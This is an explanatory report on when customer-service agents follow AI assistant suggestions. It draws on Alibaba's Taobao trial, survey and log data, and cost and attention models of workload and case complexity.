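# When workers follow AI suggestions: workload, case complexity and selective reliance

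## What does it mean to follow an AI suggestion, and how is it measured?

An AI assistant is software that proposes an answer, a diagnosis or an action to a worker who keeps the final decision. Doctors, shop managers and customer-service agents now work with such tools. Because workers can always reject the suggestions, installing an assistant does not determine how much they will use it or whether they will use it on the right occasions. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) criticize research on the subject for often conflating these two questions. Most of the terms below are meant to distinguish them.

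### One chat

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI assistant for human agents who handle after-sales chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. For example, when a customer asks what has happened to an exchange request, the assistant generates two lines that only the agent can see. One names the problem (the status of the exchange) and the other proposes a next step (speeding the exchange up). The agent can send a line with one click, copy it into the chat box and edit it, or ignore it and type something else.

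Following a suggestion means sending the text either unchanged (full adherence) or after editing it (partial adherence). The usage rate is the share of cases in which the worker does either. Ni and colleagues report that agents with the assistant followed it in 21.5% of chats (17.1% fully and 4.4% after edits). They also report a rate of 28.7%, calculated by averaging the daily rates of all agents, so that a day with five chats counts as much as a day with forty. Both figures are correct, but they weight chats differently, so it helps to check which one a study uses.

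These categories are crude. An agent who learns what the problem is from the suggestion but writes a fresh reply counts as having ignored it. Partial adherence includes both changing one word and rewriting nearly everything.

Workload is how much work a worker faces at a given moment. It can be measured by the length of the queue, the number of open cases, or the time allowed for each case. In chat work, the most convenient measure is concurrency, the number of customer chats one agent handles at the same time. Concurrency averaged 2.68 on Taobao. To illustrate its effect on a conversation, Ni and colleagues describe a hypothetical nine-minute chat in which the agent is busy with another customer for five minutes.

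Case complexity is how much a worker has to read, combine or judge to settle a case, including the case's earlier history. This definition covers at least three different things.

- There may be more to read. A customer who is writing for the fourth time about one refund brings a long record, though the decision may be easy once the agent has gone through it.
- The judgement may be harder. If the customer reports that a jacket arrived torn and the seller denies it, the file is short and the agent still doesn't know what to do.
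- The AI itself may be weaker on the case, for instance because the problem is rare and the training data held few like it. An experienced agent might find the same case easy.

The distinction matters because each kind of complexity gives a worker a different reason to follow the AI or not. When a file is long, the assistant can save reading. When a judgement is hard, the worker's own answer is less reliable, so a good second opinion is worth more. When the AI is weak on a case, following it is more likely to be a mistake. A finding that people "rely more on AI in complex cases" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of complexity the researchers varied. But researchers often leave task difficulty out when they measure reliance, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI at the right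 times.

### Right or wrong, followed or not

Once someone has checked which suggestions were correct, each case falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the suggestion was correct and whether the agent followed it. The table uses invented numbers for two agents, Lin and Wei, who each handle 100 cases with an assistant that is right in 80 of them.

| Suggestion | Worker's choice | What it amounts to | Lin | Wei |
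|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Followed | Good use of the AI | 56 | 48 |
| Right | Not followed | Underreliance | 24 | 32 |
| Wrong | Followed | Overreliance | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong | Not followed | Good rejection | 16 | 8 |

Lin and Wei both follow 60 suggestions, so both have a usage rate of 60%. A manager who looked only at that number would think they used the tool in the same way.

Lin and Wei each follow 60 of 100 suggestions, but they differ in which ones they follow. The follow-when-right rate is the share of correct suggestions that a worker follows, which is 56 of 80 (70%) for Lin and 48 of 80 (60%) for Wei. The follow-when-wrong rate is the share of incorrect suggestions that a worker follows, which is 4 of 20 (20%) for Lin and 12 of 20 (60%) for Wei. Lin's selectivity helps because Lin follows correct suggestions more often than incorrect ones. Wei follows both at the same rate, as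 would be expected on average from someone who followed 60% of suggestions at random without reading them.

Schoeffer and colleagues show that people who follow an AI equally often can differ widely in accuracy. In their example, an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a person follows it on seven. The person gets between four and ten decisions right, depending on which seven they follow.

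Papers define "overreliance" differently. In this report, it means following a wrong suggestion, judged case by case. Schoeffer and colleagues apply it to totals, so a person overrelies if they follow the AI more often than it is right. By that standard Wei underrelies, having followed 60 suggestions when 80 were right, even though 12 of the 20 wrong suggestions were among those followed. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, counts wrong final answers among the cases where the AI was wrong. When there are only two possible answers, this gives the exact rate of following wrong suggestions. In a customer chat it would not, because an agent can reject a bad reply and write a different bad one.

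### Did the suggestion change anything?

The table doesn't show whether the suggestion changed the worker's answer. When Lin follows a correct suggestion, she may have been about to write the same thing, in which case the AI saved her some typing but did not improve her judgement. To tell whether the AI changed the answer, a researcher has to know what the worker would have answered alone.

The standard way to measure this in laboratory studies is to ask participants for an answer before and after they see the AI's suggestion. In a typical experiment, from *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), a participant reads a short profile of a person, with details such as age, education and occupation, and predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The participant then sees the AI's prediction with an explanation and gives a final answer, which may differ from the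 first. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this procedure.

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved from their first answer towards the AI's, as a fraction of the distance between the two.

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice. Suppose an agent guesses that a parcel will take 10 days, the AI predicts 6, and the agent settles on 9. The agent has moved one day out of a possible four, so the weight of advice is 0.25. Ignoring the AI gives 0 and adopting its number gives 1. The measure comes from older research on advice in general and is widely used. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 samples. *In human–machine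 trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that studies of this type typically find an average of about 0.3, so people tend to favour their own first judgement.

That average can be the same for people who use advice differently. Someone who always moves three tenths of the way toward the advice scores 0.3, and so does someone who ignores seven pieces of advice out of ten and fully adopts the other three. The second person looks much more like an agent who either sends a suggested reply or doesn't. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the formula also has problems in edge cases. The value is negative if a person moves away from the advice, exceeds 1 if they overshoot it, and swings wildly when the advice is close to their first guess. Whether a high weight is good or bad also depends on the quality of the advice, which the formula doesn't include.

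Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two ratios in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* for measuring reliance when answers are either right or wrong. Both exclude cases in which the person's first answer already matched the AI's, because reliance can't be observed when the person has no conflicting answers to choose between.

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
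- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stuck to the right answer.

Suppose each of Lin's cases has only two possible answers and she writes hers down before she sees the AI's. Of the 80 correct suggestions, 50 match her answer. In the other 30 she was wrong, and she switches to the AI's answer in 6, so her relative AI reliance is 6 out of 30, or 20%. Of the 20 incorrect suggestions, 2 match her answer. In the other 18 she was right, and she keeps her answer in 16, so her relative self-reliance is 16 out of 18, or about 89%.

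Lin's follow-when-right rate of 70% looked healthy, but 50 of the 56 good suggestions she followed matched the answer she already had. The AI changed her answer for the better six times and for the worse twice. She resists bad advice well but often rejects advice that would help her. *Knowing About Knowing*, a 2023 experiment on people who overrate their own competence, defines two simpler measures that differ for the same reason. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's (60% for Lin). The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer (8 of 48 for Lin, about 17%). A usage rate taken from a company's records is closer to the agreement fraction.

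Real participants vary a great deal on the two ratios. Schemmer and colleagues had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI that was wrong on half of the selected reviews. Without explanations from the AI, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%, so participants leaned towards their own judgment, as Lin did, but less strongly. Johnson had people diagnose an invented disease in pictures of creatures built from blocks, with an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 pictures. When little was at stake, the median participant scored 61% on relative AI reliance and 42% on relative self-reliance, and so leaned towards deferring to the AI. The tasks and the error rates both differed, so we can't tell what caused the reversal. It suggests that a person's ratios with one tool on one task probably won't carry over to another.

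An employer can use the follow-when-right and follow-when-wrong rates if somebody checks the suggestions. The two ratios are harder to use because hardly any workplace makes its staff commit to an answer before the suggestion appears, and Schoeffer and colleagues add that a person who has committed to an answer may cling to it. Most of these measures also assume that advice is right or wrong and that a person accepts or rejects it, but a drafted reply can be half right, and an agent can keep the good half. Raees and Papangelis list this limitation among the gaps in the field, along with the use of novices rather than people who do the job in 20 of their 22 studies.

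### Surveys, logs and experiments

Outside the laboratory the evidence comes from three sources, and they are good for different things.

A survey is the cheapest way to find out why workers follow suggestions, or at least why they think they do, but it is weak evidence of how often they follow them. People misremember, and questions about trust are a poor substitute for questions about behaviour because, as Schoeffer and colleagues note, someone short of time may rely on a system without trusting it. Alibaba's survey was also anonymous, which probably made the answers franker but prevents anyone from comparing an agent's answers with that agent's chats.

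Usage logs record what agents did in each chat, along with the time and how many chats they were handling at once. Comparing chats where agents followed the AI with chats where they didn't is a poor way to judge whether the tool works, because it mixes the tool's effect with differences between the agents who use it more and those who use it less. On Taobao, agents with lower customer ratings before the trial used the assistant more. A manager who made this comparison would partly be comparing weaker agents with stronger ones, and might wrongly conclude that the assistant harms service.

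A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning the tool at random. Alibaba gave its assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 agents, chosen at random, and compared them with the rest. The difference between the two groups is the effect of access, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect. It is the average change caused by giving workers the tool, whether or not they use it. This is usually the number that matters to an employer deciding whether to buy the tool, because the employer's staff will also ignore it some of the time.

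The effect of use, or local average treatment effect, is the estimated change from using the tool among workers who use it because their employer gave it to them. If access saves an average of 10 seconds per chat, and workers with access use the tool in a quarter of their chats, then all of the saving has to come from that quarter, an average of 40 seconds for each chat in which they use it. In Alibaba's trial, access raised the usage rate by about 25 percentage points, so the effects of use are roughly four times the effects of access.

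The division is valid only if access to the tool has no effect when the worker doesn't use it. An agent who learns from the suggestions but types her own replies would violate that assumption. Ni and colleagues found no detectable change in speed or ratings among agents who never used the assistant. This supports the assumption for those agents, but it doesn't show whether access affects occasional users in the chats where they don't use the assistant. The estimate also doesn't apply to people who would refuse the tool under any circumstances.

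That trial randomized who had the assistant, but not which chats agents used it in, how many customers were waiting, or how complicated each case was. So it is strong evidence of how the tool affects service, but the evidence on when agents follow it still comes from logs and survey answers, with the usual weaknesses of both. To show that a busy hour or a complicated case causes people to follow the assistant more, a researcher has to vary the workload or the complexity of the cases.

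## When do customer-service agents say they follow the AI, and do their records agree?

Alibaba asked its agents when they follow the assistant and also recorded what they did with each suggestion. Two thirds of the agents who answered said they tend to follow it when they are busy, and about half said they do so on complex cases. The records show that agents followed it slightly less often when they were busy than when they were not, but the difference was very small.

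### The trial

Taobao's after-sales service deals with returns, refunds, exchanges and repairs, and handled about 400,000 chats a day at the time of the trial. According to the July 2026 revision of Ni and colleagues' paper, a customer starts with a chatbot that looks up the order and proposes one of a fixed set of solutions. If that doesn't solve the problem, the customer can ask for a person. An algorithm picks the agent, so agents can't choose only the chats that suit the assistant.

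The trial ran from January 23 to February 19, 2024. All 5,940 agents had been in the job for less than a year, with an average of 124 days. The dataset holds about 2.56 million chats, including those from the four weeks before the trial, when nobody had the assistant. The chats relevant to when agents follow the assistant are the 543,651 that the 2,895 agents who had it handled during the trial. Alibaba released the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended.

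All agents, with or without the assistant, had a sidebar showing the customer's orders and past contacts, along with a searchable library of standard replies and procedures. The assistant added its two lines only at the start of the chat.

The assistant made suggestions only at the start of a case, so an agent who "ignored the AI" on a hard case ignored only its opening suggestion. This limits what the logs can show about complex cases, because many become difficult later, when the seller refuses a refund or the customer disputes the answer. Agents could also read a customer's history in the sidebar with or without the assistant.

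### What the agents said

Five months after the trial, Alibaba sent an anonymous survey through its workplace messaging app to agents who had the assistant, asking what they thought of it. The company received 834 valid answers. In one question, it listed four conditions and asked agents under which ones they tend to follow the assistant.

| Condition | Share of agents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Peak hours or periods of high workload | 66.9% |
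| Complex cases requiring customer history review | 52.4% |
| Simple cases | 28.2% |
| Relatively light workload | 8.8% |

The shares add up to 156%, so agents could choose more than one option, and on average they chose about one and a half. At least 19% chose both peak hours and complex cases, because those two shares add up to 119%. At least 24% chose neither workload option. Some of them may follow the assistant equally often whether or not they are busy, but the list had no option for that.

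The wording is also ambiguous. "Complex cases requiring customer history review" combines two kinds of complexity, a long file and a hard judgement, and an agent who finds the assistant useful for only one of them would probably still tick the box. "Tend to follow" could mean that an agent follows a larger share of suggestions in those conditions, or only that the agent thinks of those occasions first.

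In the survey, 47.1% of agents said they "sometimes" follow the suggestions, 41.6% said "often", 6.7% said "never" and 4.6% said "always". Ni and colleagues regard this as broadly in line with the average usage rate of 28.7% in the trial, but that is hard to judge because agents may mean different things by "sometimes" and "often". Only "never" and "always" have a definite meaning. In the trial, 17.9% of agents never used the assistant and 6.2% used it in every chat, although a note to the graph suggests that these may be shares of agent-days (one agent's chats on one day) rather than of agents. If they are shares of agents, people who never use the assistant were much rarer in the survey than in the trial.

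The agents also rated the ways the assistant helped them, putting faster replies first and understanding customers' cases second. These ratings are at least consistent with the survey's two most popular conditions, since replying faster matters most when customers are waiting and help with understanding is most useful when a case is complicated.

### What the logs recorded

Over the four weeks, agents sent AI suggestions unchanged in a steadily growing share of chats, while the share in which they edited one first stayed about level. Ni and colleagues attribute the rise to growing familiarity and fading scepticism. Agents might also have become less careful about what they sent, and we can't tell from the trend alone which explanation is right.

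Ni and colleagues ran a regression on nearly all of the 543,651 chats to find out in which ones agents used the assistant. It compares each agent's chats with one another, so the results aren't affected by some agents liking the assistant more than others. It also controls for anything that changed usage for everybody on a particular day, including the general upward trend. The table gives the results in percentage points, against an average usage rate of 21.5%.

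| Feature of the chat | Change in usage rate |
|---|---|
| Each further chat the agent has open at the start | −0.6 |
| Customer's first contact, compared with a repeat contact | +0.8 |
| Each further year the customer has been on Taobao | +0.1 |
| Refund, compared with "other" issues | +1.7 |
| Shipping fee, compared with "other" issues | +1.9 |
| Exchange, compared with "other" issues | +1.4 |
| Reshipment, compared with "other" issues | +2.1 |
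| Repair, compared with "other" issues | +2.3 |

All of these are statistically significant, as expected with half a million chats, but they are tiny. An agent who goes from one open chat to five would be expected to follow the assistant about 2.4 percentage points less often, or in roughly one fewer chat out of forty.

Even that small drop may have causes other than agents reacting to their workload. Chats in which agents use the assistant tend to be slightly shorter, so an agent who has been following it a lot will have fewer chats open when the next one begins. An agent can also have many chats open because several are running long, not because many customers are arriving. Either could produce a weak negative relationship between concurrency and usage even if no agent ignores the assistant because they are busy.

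In a separate regression, Ni and colleagues found that agents who had averaged one more simultaneous chat before the trial had a usage rate 10.7 percentage points lower, after adjustment for age, sex, time in the job, earlier customer ratings and earlier chat length. This difference between agents is about eighteen times the effect of one more open chat on the same agent. Because an agent's own usage hardly changes when more chats come in, the gap probably reflects some other difference between agents rather than workload itself. Agents who can handle many chats at once may have their own set phrases ready, or type quickly enough that a suggestion saves them little. Newer agents also used the assistant more.

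The overall usage rates reflect the same pattern. Average usage is 28.7% when every agent-day counts equally and 21.5% when every chat does, which can only happen if usage was lower on agent-days with many chats. This gap mixes the effect of busy days with the kind of agent who has many of them, so it doesn't prove that people ignore the AI because they are busy. The regression on individual chats suggests that the agent matters far more than how busy the day is.

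The logs provide less evidence about complexity, because none of the features in the table measures it well. Repeat contacts, the closest match to cases with a history, made up about a quarter of the chats, and agents followed the assistant slightly less in them. But a case with a long history can be easier to decide than a bitter dispute raised in a first contact. A customer's years on Taobao are another rough sign of how much there is to read, but agents used the assistant slightly more with longer-standing customers. The difference would be about one percentage point for a customer who joined ten years earlier than another.

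How often agents followed the assistant also varied little by type of issue. The five named types account for about 97% of the chats, with refunds alone making up over three quarters, and their usage rates are within one percentage point of each other. Agents followed the assistant a little less on the remaining "other" issues, which are perhaps less standard.

So the logs conflict with the survey more clearly on workload than on complexity. The survey suggests that agents use the AI more on complex cases. The logs show no such increase for repeat contacts or unusual issues, but a better measure of complexity might reveal one.

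### Why the two might disagree

The effects in the logs are small, but they are still hard to reconcile with most agents following the assistant more when they have many chats open. If most did, usage should rise with concurrency, and the regression is precise enough to rule out a substantial average rise. If two thirds of agents raised their usage rate by just one percentage point for each extra chat, the remaining third would have to lower theirs by almost four points per chat to produce the average fall of 0.6 points. Yet only 8.8% of agents in the survey said they tend to follow the assistant when work is light.

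The survey may have included agents outside the trial. Everyone in the trial had less than a year in the job when it began, so none of them could have had more than about a year and a half by the time of the survey. Yet 19.1% of the respondents, or about 159 people, reported more than two years. Alternatively, these respondents may have been in the trial and counted earlier customer-service jobs.

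These veterans alone can't have produced the pattern. Even if all 159 had chosen peak hours and complex cases, and none had chosen light workload or simple cases, 59% of the remaining respondents would still have chosen peak hours and 11% light workload. Among the same respondents, 41% would have chosen complex cases and 35% simple ones.

Nonresponse is a harder problem, because no calculation can show what the missing agents would have said. Even if all 834 respondents had been in the trial, they would be only 29% of the agents who had the assistant. Agents who never used it had little reason to fill in a survey about it, and others had probably left the job by then. The small share of "never" answers suggests that the survey missed some non-users, though some may have started using the assistant in the meantime.

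The assistant may also have changed during those five months. If a later version gave agents a better account of a customer's history, that could explain why half of them said they follow it on cases that need a history review, even if the version in the trial was no more useful on those cases than on others. The published data don't rule this out. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate system, developed by Alibaba in May 2024, that chats with customers by itself while an agent supervises. That system can't explain the survey answers, because Alibaba first deployed it in a trial in mid-August, about a month after the survey.

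Then there is memory. Two recent studies show what kinds of mistakes people make about their own use of AI.

- In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that they would use AI on 33% of tasks, and the actual rate was 47%. They were furthest out on easy tasks, where they predicted 20% and the actual rate was 38%.
- In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), researchers compared what people said about their use of chatbots with their usage data. People underestimated how often they asked chatbots subjective personal questions and overestimated their other uses.

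If Alibaba's agents similarly overlook their AI use on easy tasks, they may send a suggested reply about a routine refund without noticing, but remember a complicated case where the assistant helped. The 28.2% figure for simple cases would then be too low. However, people in *The efficiency-gain illusion* did use AI more on difficult tasks (57%) than on easy ones, so their predictions exaggerated a real difference. They were also predicting their use, while Alibaba's agents were recalling theirs. Neither study tested whether people misjudge how their use changes when they are busy.

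The Alibaba data also show a mismatch between agents' comments and their behaviour. Ni and colleagues infer from the written comments of top-ranked agents, many of whom worried about accuracy, that these agents often verified the assistant's output before using it. In the trial, however, the fifth of agents with the best earlier ratings took an average of 6.4 seconds to adopt or reject a suggestion, and the fifth with the worst took 7.7 seconds. After adjustment, the two groups' times barely differ. Checking a suggestion against a customer's record would normally take longer than six seconds, so either the best agents check very fast or they check less than their comments suggest.

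Concurrency is a reasonable measure of how divided an agent's attention is, and it helps that Alibaba recorded it at the start of each chat, just when the suggestion appeared. But it doesn't reliably identify peak hours, because it doesn't count the customers waiting in the queue. If agents can take only a few chats at a time, an agent may have three open in both a moderately busy hour and a frantic one, and the regression would treat the two hours as the same.

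The regression would also miss a rise in use shared by all agents on busy days, because it removes whatever affected all of them on a given day. If every agent followed the assistant ten percentage points more often on the busiest day of the month, the results would not show it. The regression doesn't adjust for the hour of the day either, so if agents see different kinds of customers at noon and at midnight, some of that difference may end up in the figure for concurrency.

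The agents may have been thinking of major promotions, when Taobao's service handles up to one million chats a day, according to Wang and colleagues. An ordinary trial day probably had around 0.7 million, since after-sales chats make up a little over half of the total. They also report that agents earn a basic amount for each chat they resolve, multiplied by a quality bonus, so fast replies earn agents the most money during promotions. Agents may well follow the assistant more on those days, and the published results don't rule this out. Alibaba could check with its existing logs, which record the time of every chat.

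Perhaps the most likely explanation for the answers on workload is that agents reported when they followed the most suggestions, while the logs measured the share of chats in which they followed one. An agent who handles 100 chats, 70 of them in busy hours, and follows the assistant in 20% of chats whatever the hour will follow 14 suggestions in busy hours and 6 in quiet ones. If asked when she tends to follow it, she could honestly answer "when it's busy", even though her rate is the same all day.

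This wouldn't explain the answers about complexity. Most after-sales chats are presumably simple, so an agent who followed the assistant equally often on every kind of case would follow it mostly on simple ones, and more agents should have chosen that answer. So many chose complex cases instead that they seem to see a particular use for the assistant there, even if the trial's logs, which measure complexity poorly, don't show them following it more.

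## Why would workload or a complex case change the decision?

When agents are busy, each minute matters more. They can save time by sending the assistant's suggestion without checking it, or by leaving it unread and typing a reply they already know. A complex case may make them rely on the assistant more, because the case takes longer to work through, or less, because the AI may get it wrong. A simple model of these trade-offs shows when each effect is larger. It also suggests how most of Alibaba's agents could say they follow the assistant at busy times while the logs show no average increase in how often they do.

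### Three choices and what they cost

Suppose an agent can follow a suggestion at once, check it before deciding, or answer without reading it. Each choice takes time and carries some risk of error.

| Choice | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|
| Follow at once | w·t_r + L(1 − p) |
| Check, then decide | w(t_r + t_c) + L(1 − p)(1 − d) |
| Answer without reading the suggestion | w·t_o + L(1 − q) |

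Here w is the value of a minute, which goes up when customers are waiting, and L is the loss from an error. The AI is right with probability p, and the agent working alone is right with probability q. Checking catches a share d of the AI's errors. Reading the suggestion takes t_r minutes, checking it takes t_c minutes, and answering alone takes t_o minutes.

Suppose an error costs 10 yuan, the AI is right 85% of the time and the agent is right 90% of the time. Checking a suggestion takes a minute and catches 80% of the AI's errors. Reading one takes 0.1 minutes (six seconds), close to the time Alibaba's agents took to adopt or reject a suggestion. Suppose also that two agents differ only in speed. A novice needs two minutes to answer alone, while a practised agent has a reply ready and needs six seconds.

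| Choice | Quiet hour (w = 0.5) | Rush (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow at once, either agent | 1.55 | 1.70 |
| Check, then decide, either agent | 0.85 | 2.50 |
| Answer alone, novice | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Answer alone, practised agent | 1.05 | 1.20 |

Both agents do best by checking the AI's suggestions in the quiet hour, but in the rush the novice does best by following them at once and the practised agent by ignoring them.

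Checking is cheaper than following the AI at once as long as the time spent checking, w·t_c, costs less than the errors it catches, L(1 − p)d. In the example, catching those errors saves an average of 1.20 yuan per case, so the novice stops checking when a minute of work is worth more than 1.20 yuan. The practised agent stops earlier, at 0.70 yuan a minute, because writing her own reply takes no longer than reading the AI's.

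When the two agents check, 3% of their answers are wrong. In the rush, the novice's error rate rises to 15%, the same as the AI's, and the practised agent's rises to 10%. A manager who saw only that the practised agent had stopped using the tool might worry more about her than about the novice, who is now sending every error the AI makes.

An agent who checks every suggestion, and never rejects a right one by mistake, still follows 88% of them, because 85% are right and another 3% are wrong but go undetected. In a rush, a novice's usage can therefore rise by at most 12 percentage points, while a practised agent's falls by 88. If 12% of a team were practised agents and the rest novices, the team's usage rate would not change, even though 88% of its members were following the AI more.

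That could reconcile the survey with the logs, but it fits Taobao only loosely. Usage there was 21.5%, so most agents had plenty of room to follow more suggestions when they were busy. Ni and colleagues also found lower usage among agents who were used to handling many chats at once, which supports the model better if those agents resemble the practised agent described here.

The cost of an error also has to be its cost to the agent, because she decides whether to check. If an error costs the company 10 yuan but the agent loses only 5 through her bonus, the novice stops checking when a minute is worth 0.60 yuan instead of 1.20. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, cites earlier evidence that people overrely less when checking is more worthwhile to them. It also cites evidence that the type of task can change how much people rely on AI without changing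 how much they report trusting it. Both findings fit the idea that reliance depends on costs as well as attitudes.

The formula slightly understates the cost of checking, because it assumes that an agent who catches an error can fix it instantly and perfectly. If she instead has to write her own reply, which takes the usual time and has the usual 10% risk of error, checking in the quiet hour costs the novice 1.09 yuan and the practised agent 0.98 yuan, and both would still check.

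A bigger simplification is that the agent knows all these numbers. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulates people who have the same three options but must learn how good the AI is. They learn whether an answer is right only if they check it. If they accept it unchecked, they get a less precise and more favorable impression of the AI. A rush could therefore have a lasting effect, because people who stop checking also stop collecting the evidence that would lead them to start again.

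Biswas also lets the simulated people see whether their peers accept AI answers unchecked, which makes it more attractive to do the same. In one set of simulations, this raised overreliance from about 0.30 to 0.51, on a scale that weights unchecked AI answers by how wrong they were. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and don't measure any real workplace, but the mechanism is plausible in an office where everyone can see who clears the queue fastest.

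### What a complex case changes

The effect of complexity in the model depends on its source, because a longer file, a harder judgement and a weaker AI change different terms. The table starts from the novice in the quiet hour and changes a few numbers at a time. On a long file, answering without the AI takes six minutes and checking takes three.

| Case | Follow at once | Check, then decide | Answer alone |
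|---|---|---|---|
| Long file, AI as accurate as before | **1.55** | 1.85 | 4.00 |
| Long file, AI lacks context (p = 0.5) | 5.05 | **2.55** | 4.00 |
| The same, and checking rarely shows the gap (d = 0.2) | 5.05 | 5.55 | **4.00** |
| Hard judgement, short file (q = 0.7, d = 0.3) | **1.55** | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| Simple case (p = q = 0.98, t_o = 0.3) | **0.25** | 0.59 | 0.35 |

When a customer has a long history, an agent has more reason to use the AI's suggestion because the alternatives are slower. She is also less likely to check it, since she would have to read much of the file to know whether it is right. This applies almost as much to a practised agent as to the novice, because a stock reply doesn't help with a dispute she hasn't read about.

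The advantage disappears if the AI has missed something. Suppose a seller promised a refund by phone and nobody recorded it. An agent who suspects this should check the file or, if the gap wouldn't be visible there, ask the customer and work out her own answer. But she may not suspect it, because a suggestion based on an incomplete record can read just as well as one based on a complete one.

When a judgement is hard, the agent has more reason to prefer the AI's answer to her own, but she is also worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. In the example, these two effects make following the AI at once and checking its suggestion first almost equally good choices. So an agent may be right to rely on the AI in such cases and still have little protection when it is wrong.

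Following the AI instead of answering alone saves only 0.10 yuan on a simple case, compared with 2.45 yuan on the long file when the AI is accurate. The saving on a simple case is so small that habit or a minor annoyance with the interface could decide whether a worker follows the AI. This could explain why more of Alibaba's agents picked complex cases than simple ones in the survey, if they were thinking of where the assistant helps them most.

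Workload and complexity also interact. In the rush, at 2 yuan a minute, following the suggestion at once is the cheapest choice in every row of the table. Even where the AI is wrong half the time, reading the long file would cost more than the errors it would prevent. If errors on such cases cost 20 yuan instead of 10, which is plausible for a customer who has already complained three times, the agent would check the suggestion as long as checking still caught most errors.

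Biswas's simulations give a similar result for difficulty. In that model, harder tasks make both people and the AI less accurate and make checking more demanding. With a poor AI, overreliance rises from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest, compared with 0.16 on the hardest tasks with a better AI. It rises partly because an AI that makes more errors gives people more errors to accept. But the simulated people fell furthest short of their best available choice when they had a good AI and hard tasks, because they deferred to it too readily.

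### Paying attention at a price

In the cost model, a worker either spends a minute on a check or skips it. In rational inattention, a theory from economics, people instead choose how closely to look at something, and each reduction in their uncertainty takes mental effort. *Human and Machine*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (*Management Science*, 2024), applies the theory to decisions made with a machine's help.

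Their worker makes a yes-or-no decision and already has some idea of the likely answer. The machine contributes accurate but incomplete information, which takes no effort to absorb. The worker then looks into the case until she is confident enough to decide, and the confidence she requires depends on the price of attention, written λ. If a right decision is worth 1, she stops looking when her confidence reaches

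e^(1/λ) ÷ (1 + e^(1/λ)).

She needs to be about 97% sure before deciding when attention takes little effort (λ = 0.3), but only 73% sure when time pressure or multitasking makes it harder (λ = 1). If she starts out more confident than the level she needs, she doesn't look at all.

Suppose one refund claim in five is fraudulent. An agent who knows this is 80% sure that any given claim is honest. In a rush, she needs to be only 73% sure to decide without looking, so she approves every claim and is right 80% of the time. Now suppose an AI clears half the claims with certainty and flags the other half, of which 40% are fraudulent. She is only 60% sure that a flagged claim is honest, so she looks at it. Her overall accuracy rises to about 87%, but the AI has made her work harder when she has the least attention to spare.

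In a quiet hour, the same AI cuts the agent's total effort by about a quarter, because she can skip the half of the claims that it clears instead of looking into every one. Her accuracy also rises, from about 97% to 98%.

These numbers are invented, but the reversal is one of the main results of *Human and Machine*, which reports that the machine can increase mental effort when people are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking. Decisions can also take longer, according to a summary by ESMT Berlin, the business school where two of the three researchers work. An employer who installs an assistant to relieve tired staff might therefore increase their mental effort instead.

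In this theory, the AI always improves overall accuracy, but it can increase one kind of error. Without the AI, the rushed agent approves every claim, so she never refuses an honest customer. With it, she wrongly refuses about 4% of all claims, while the share she wrongly approves falls from 20% to about 10%. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to refuse an honest customer than to pay a dishonest one.

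Under enough time pressure, the agent stops looking at flagged claims too. When λ is above about 2.5, she needs less than 60% confidence to decide without looking. Since 60% of flagged claims are not fraudulent, she approves them all, and the AI no longer changes any of her decisions. If 60% were fraudulent instead of 40%, she would refuse them all without looking. So extreme pressure can lead her to ignore the AI or to follow it blindly, depending on how likely a flagged claim is to be fraudulent. The cost model also produced both reactions, but in that model they came from differences in the agents' speed.

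The model's prediction of better accuracy depends on the assumption that the machine never misleads anyone, so any claim it clears is honest. Alibaba's assistant can name the wrong problem, and this version of the model doesn't account for an agent who is worse off because she believed it. Boyacı and colleagues extend the model to people who give the machine's message less weight than it deserves. Accuracy still rises, but mistrust is another source of work. An agent who was nearly sure that a claim was fraudulent, and would have refused it without a second look, may go back to the file when an AI she only partly trusts clears it.

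### Complacency when tasks compete

A person may believe she is checking when she is barely taking anything in, a possibility that neither of these models includes. Human-factors researchers, who study how people operate machines, worry about this and call it complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, finds that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

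In the cost model, complacency lowers d, the share of the AI's errors that checking catches. Suppose juggling several chats lowers d from 80% to 30%, but the agent doesn't notice. She still spends a minute checking each suggestion, and she thinks 3% of her answers are wrong when the true figure is 10.5%. In the quiet-hour example, checking then actually costs 1.60 yuan per case, slightly more than following the suggestion at once. She would do better either to check properly or to skip the check.

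It is less clear that complacency would make a customer-service agent follow more suggestions. In the classic case, an operator monitors an automated control system that carries on unless the operator steps in, so its errors go uncorrected when the operator isn't paying attention. On Taobao, the agent has to click or copy a suggestion before the customer sees it, so she may never use one that appears while her attention is elsewhere. Other demands on her attention could therefore lead her to use fewer suggestions and still make her less careful with the ones she sends.

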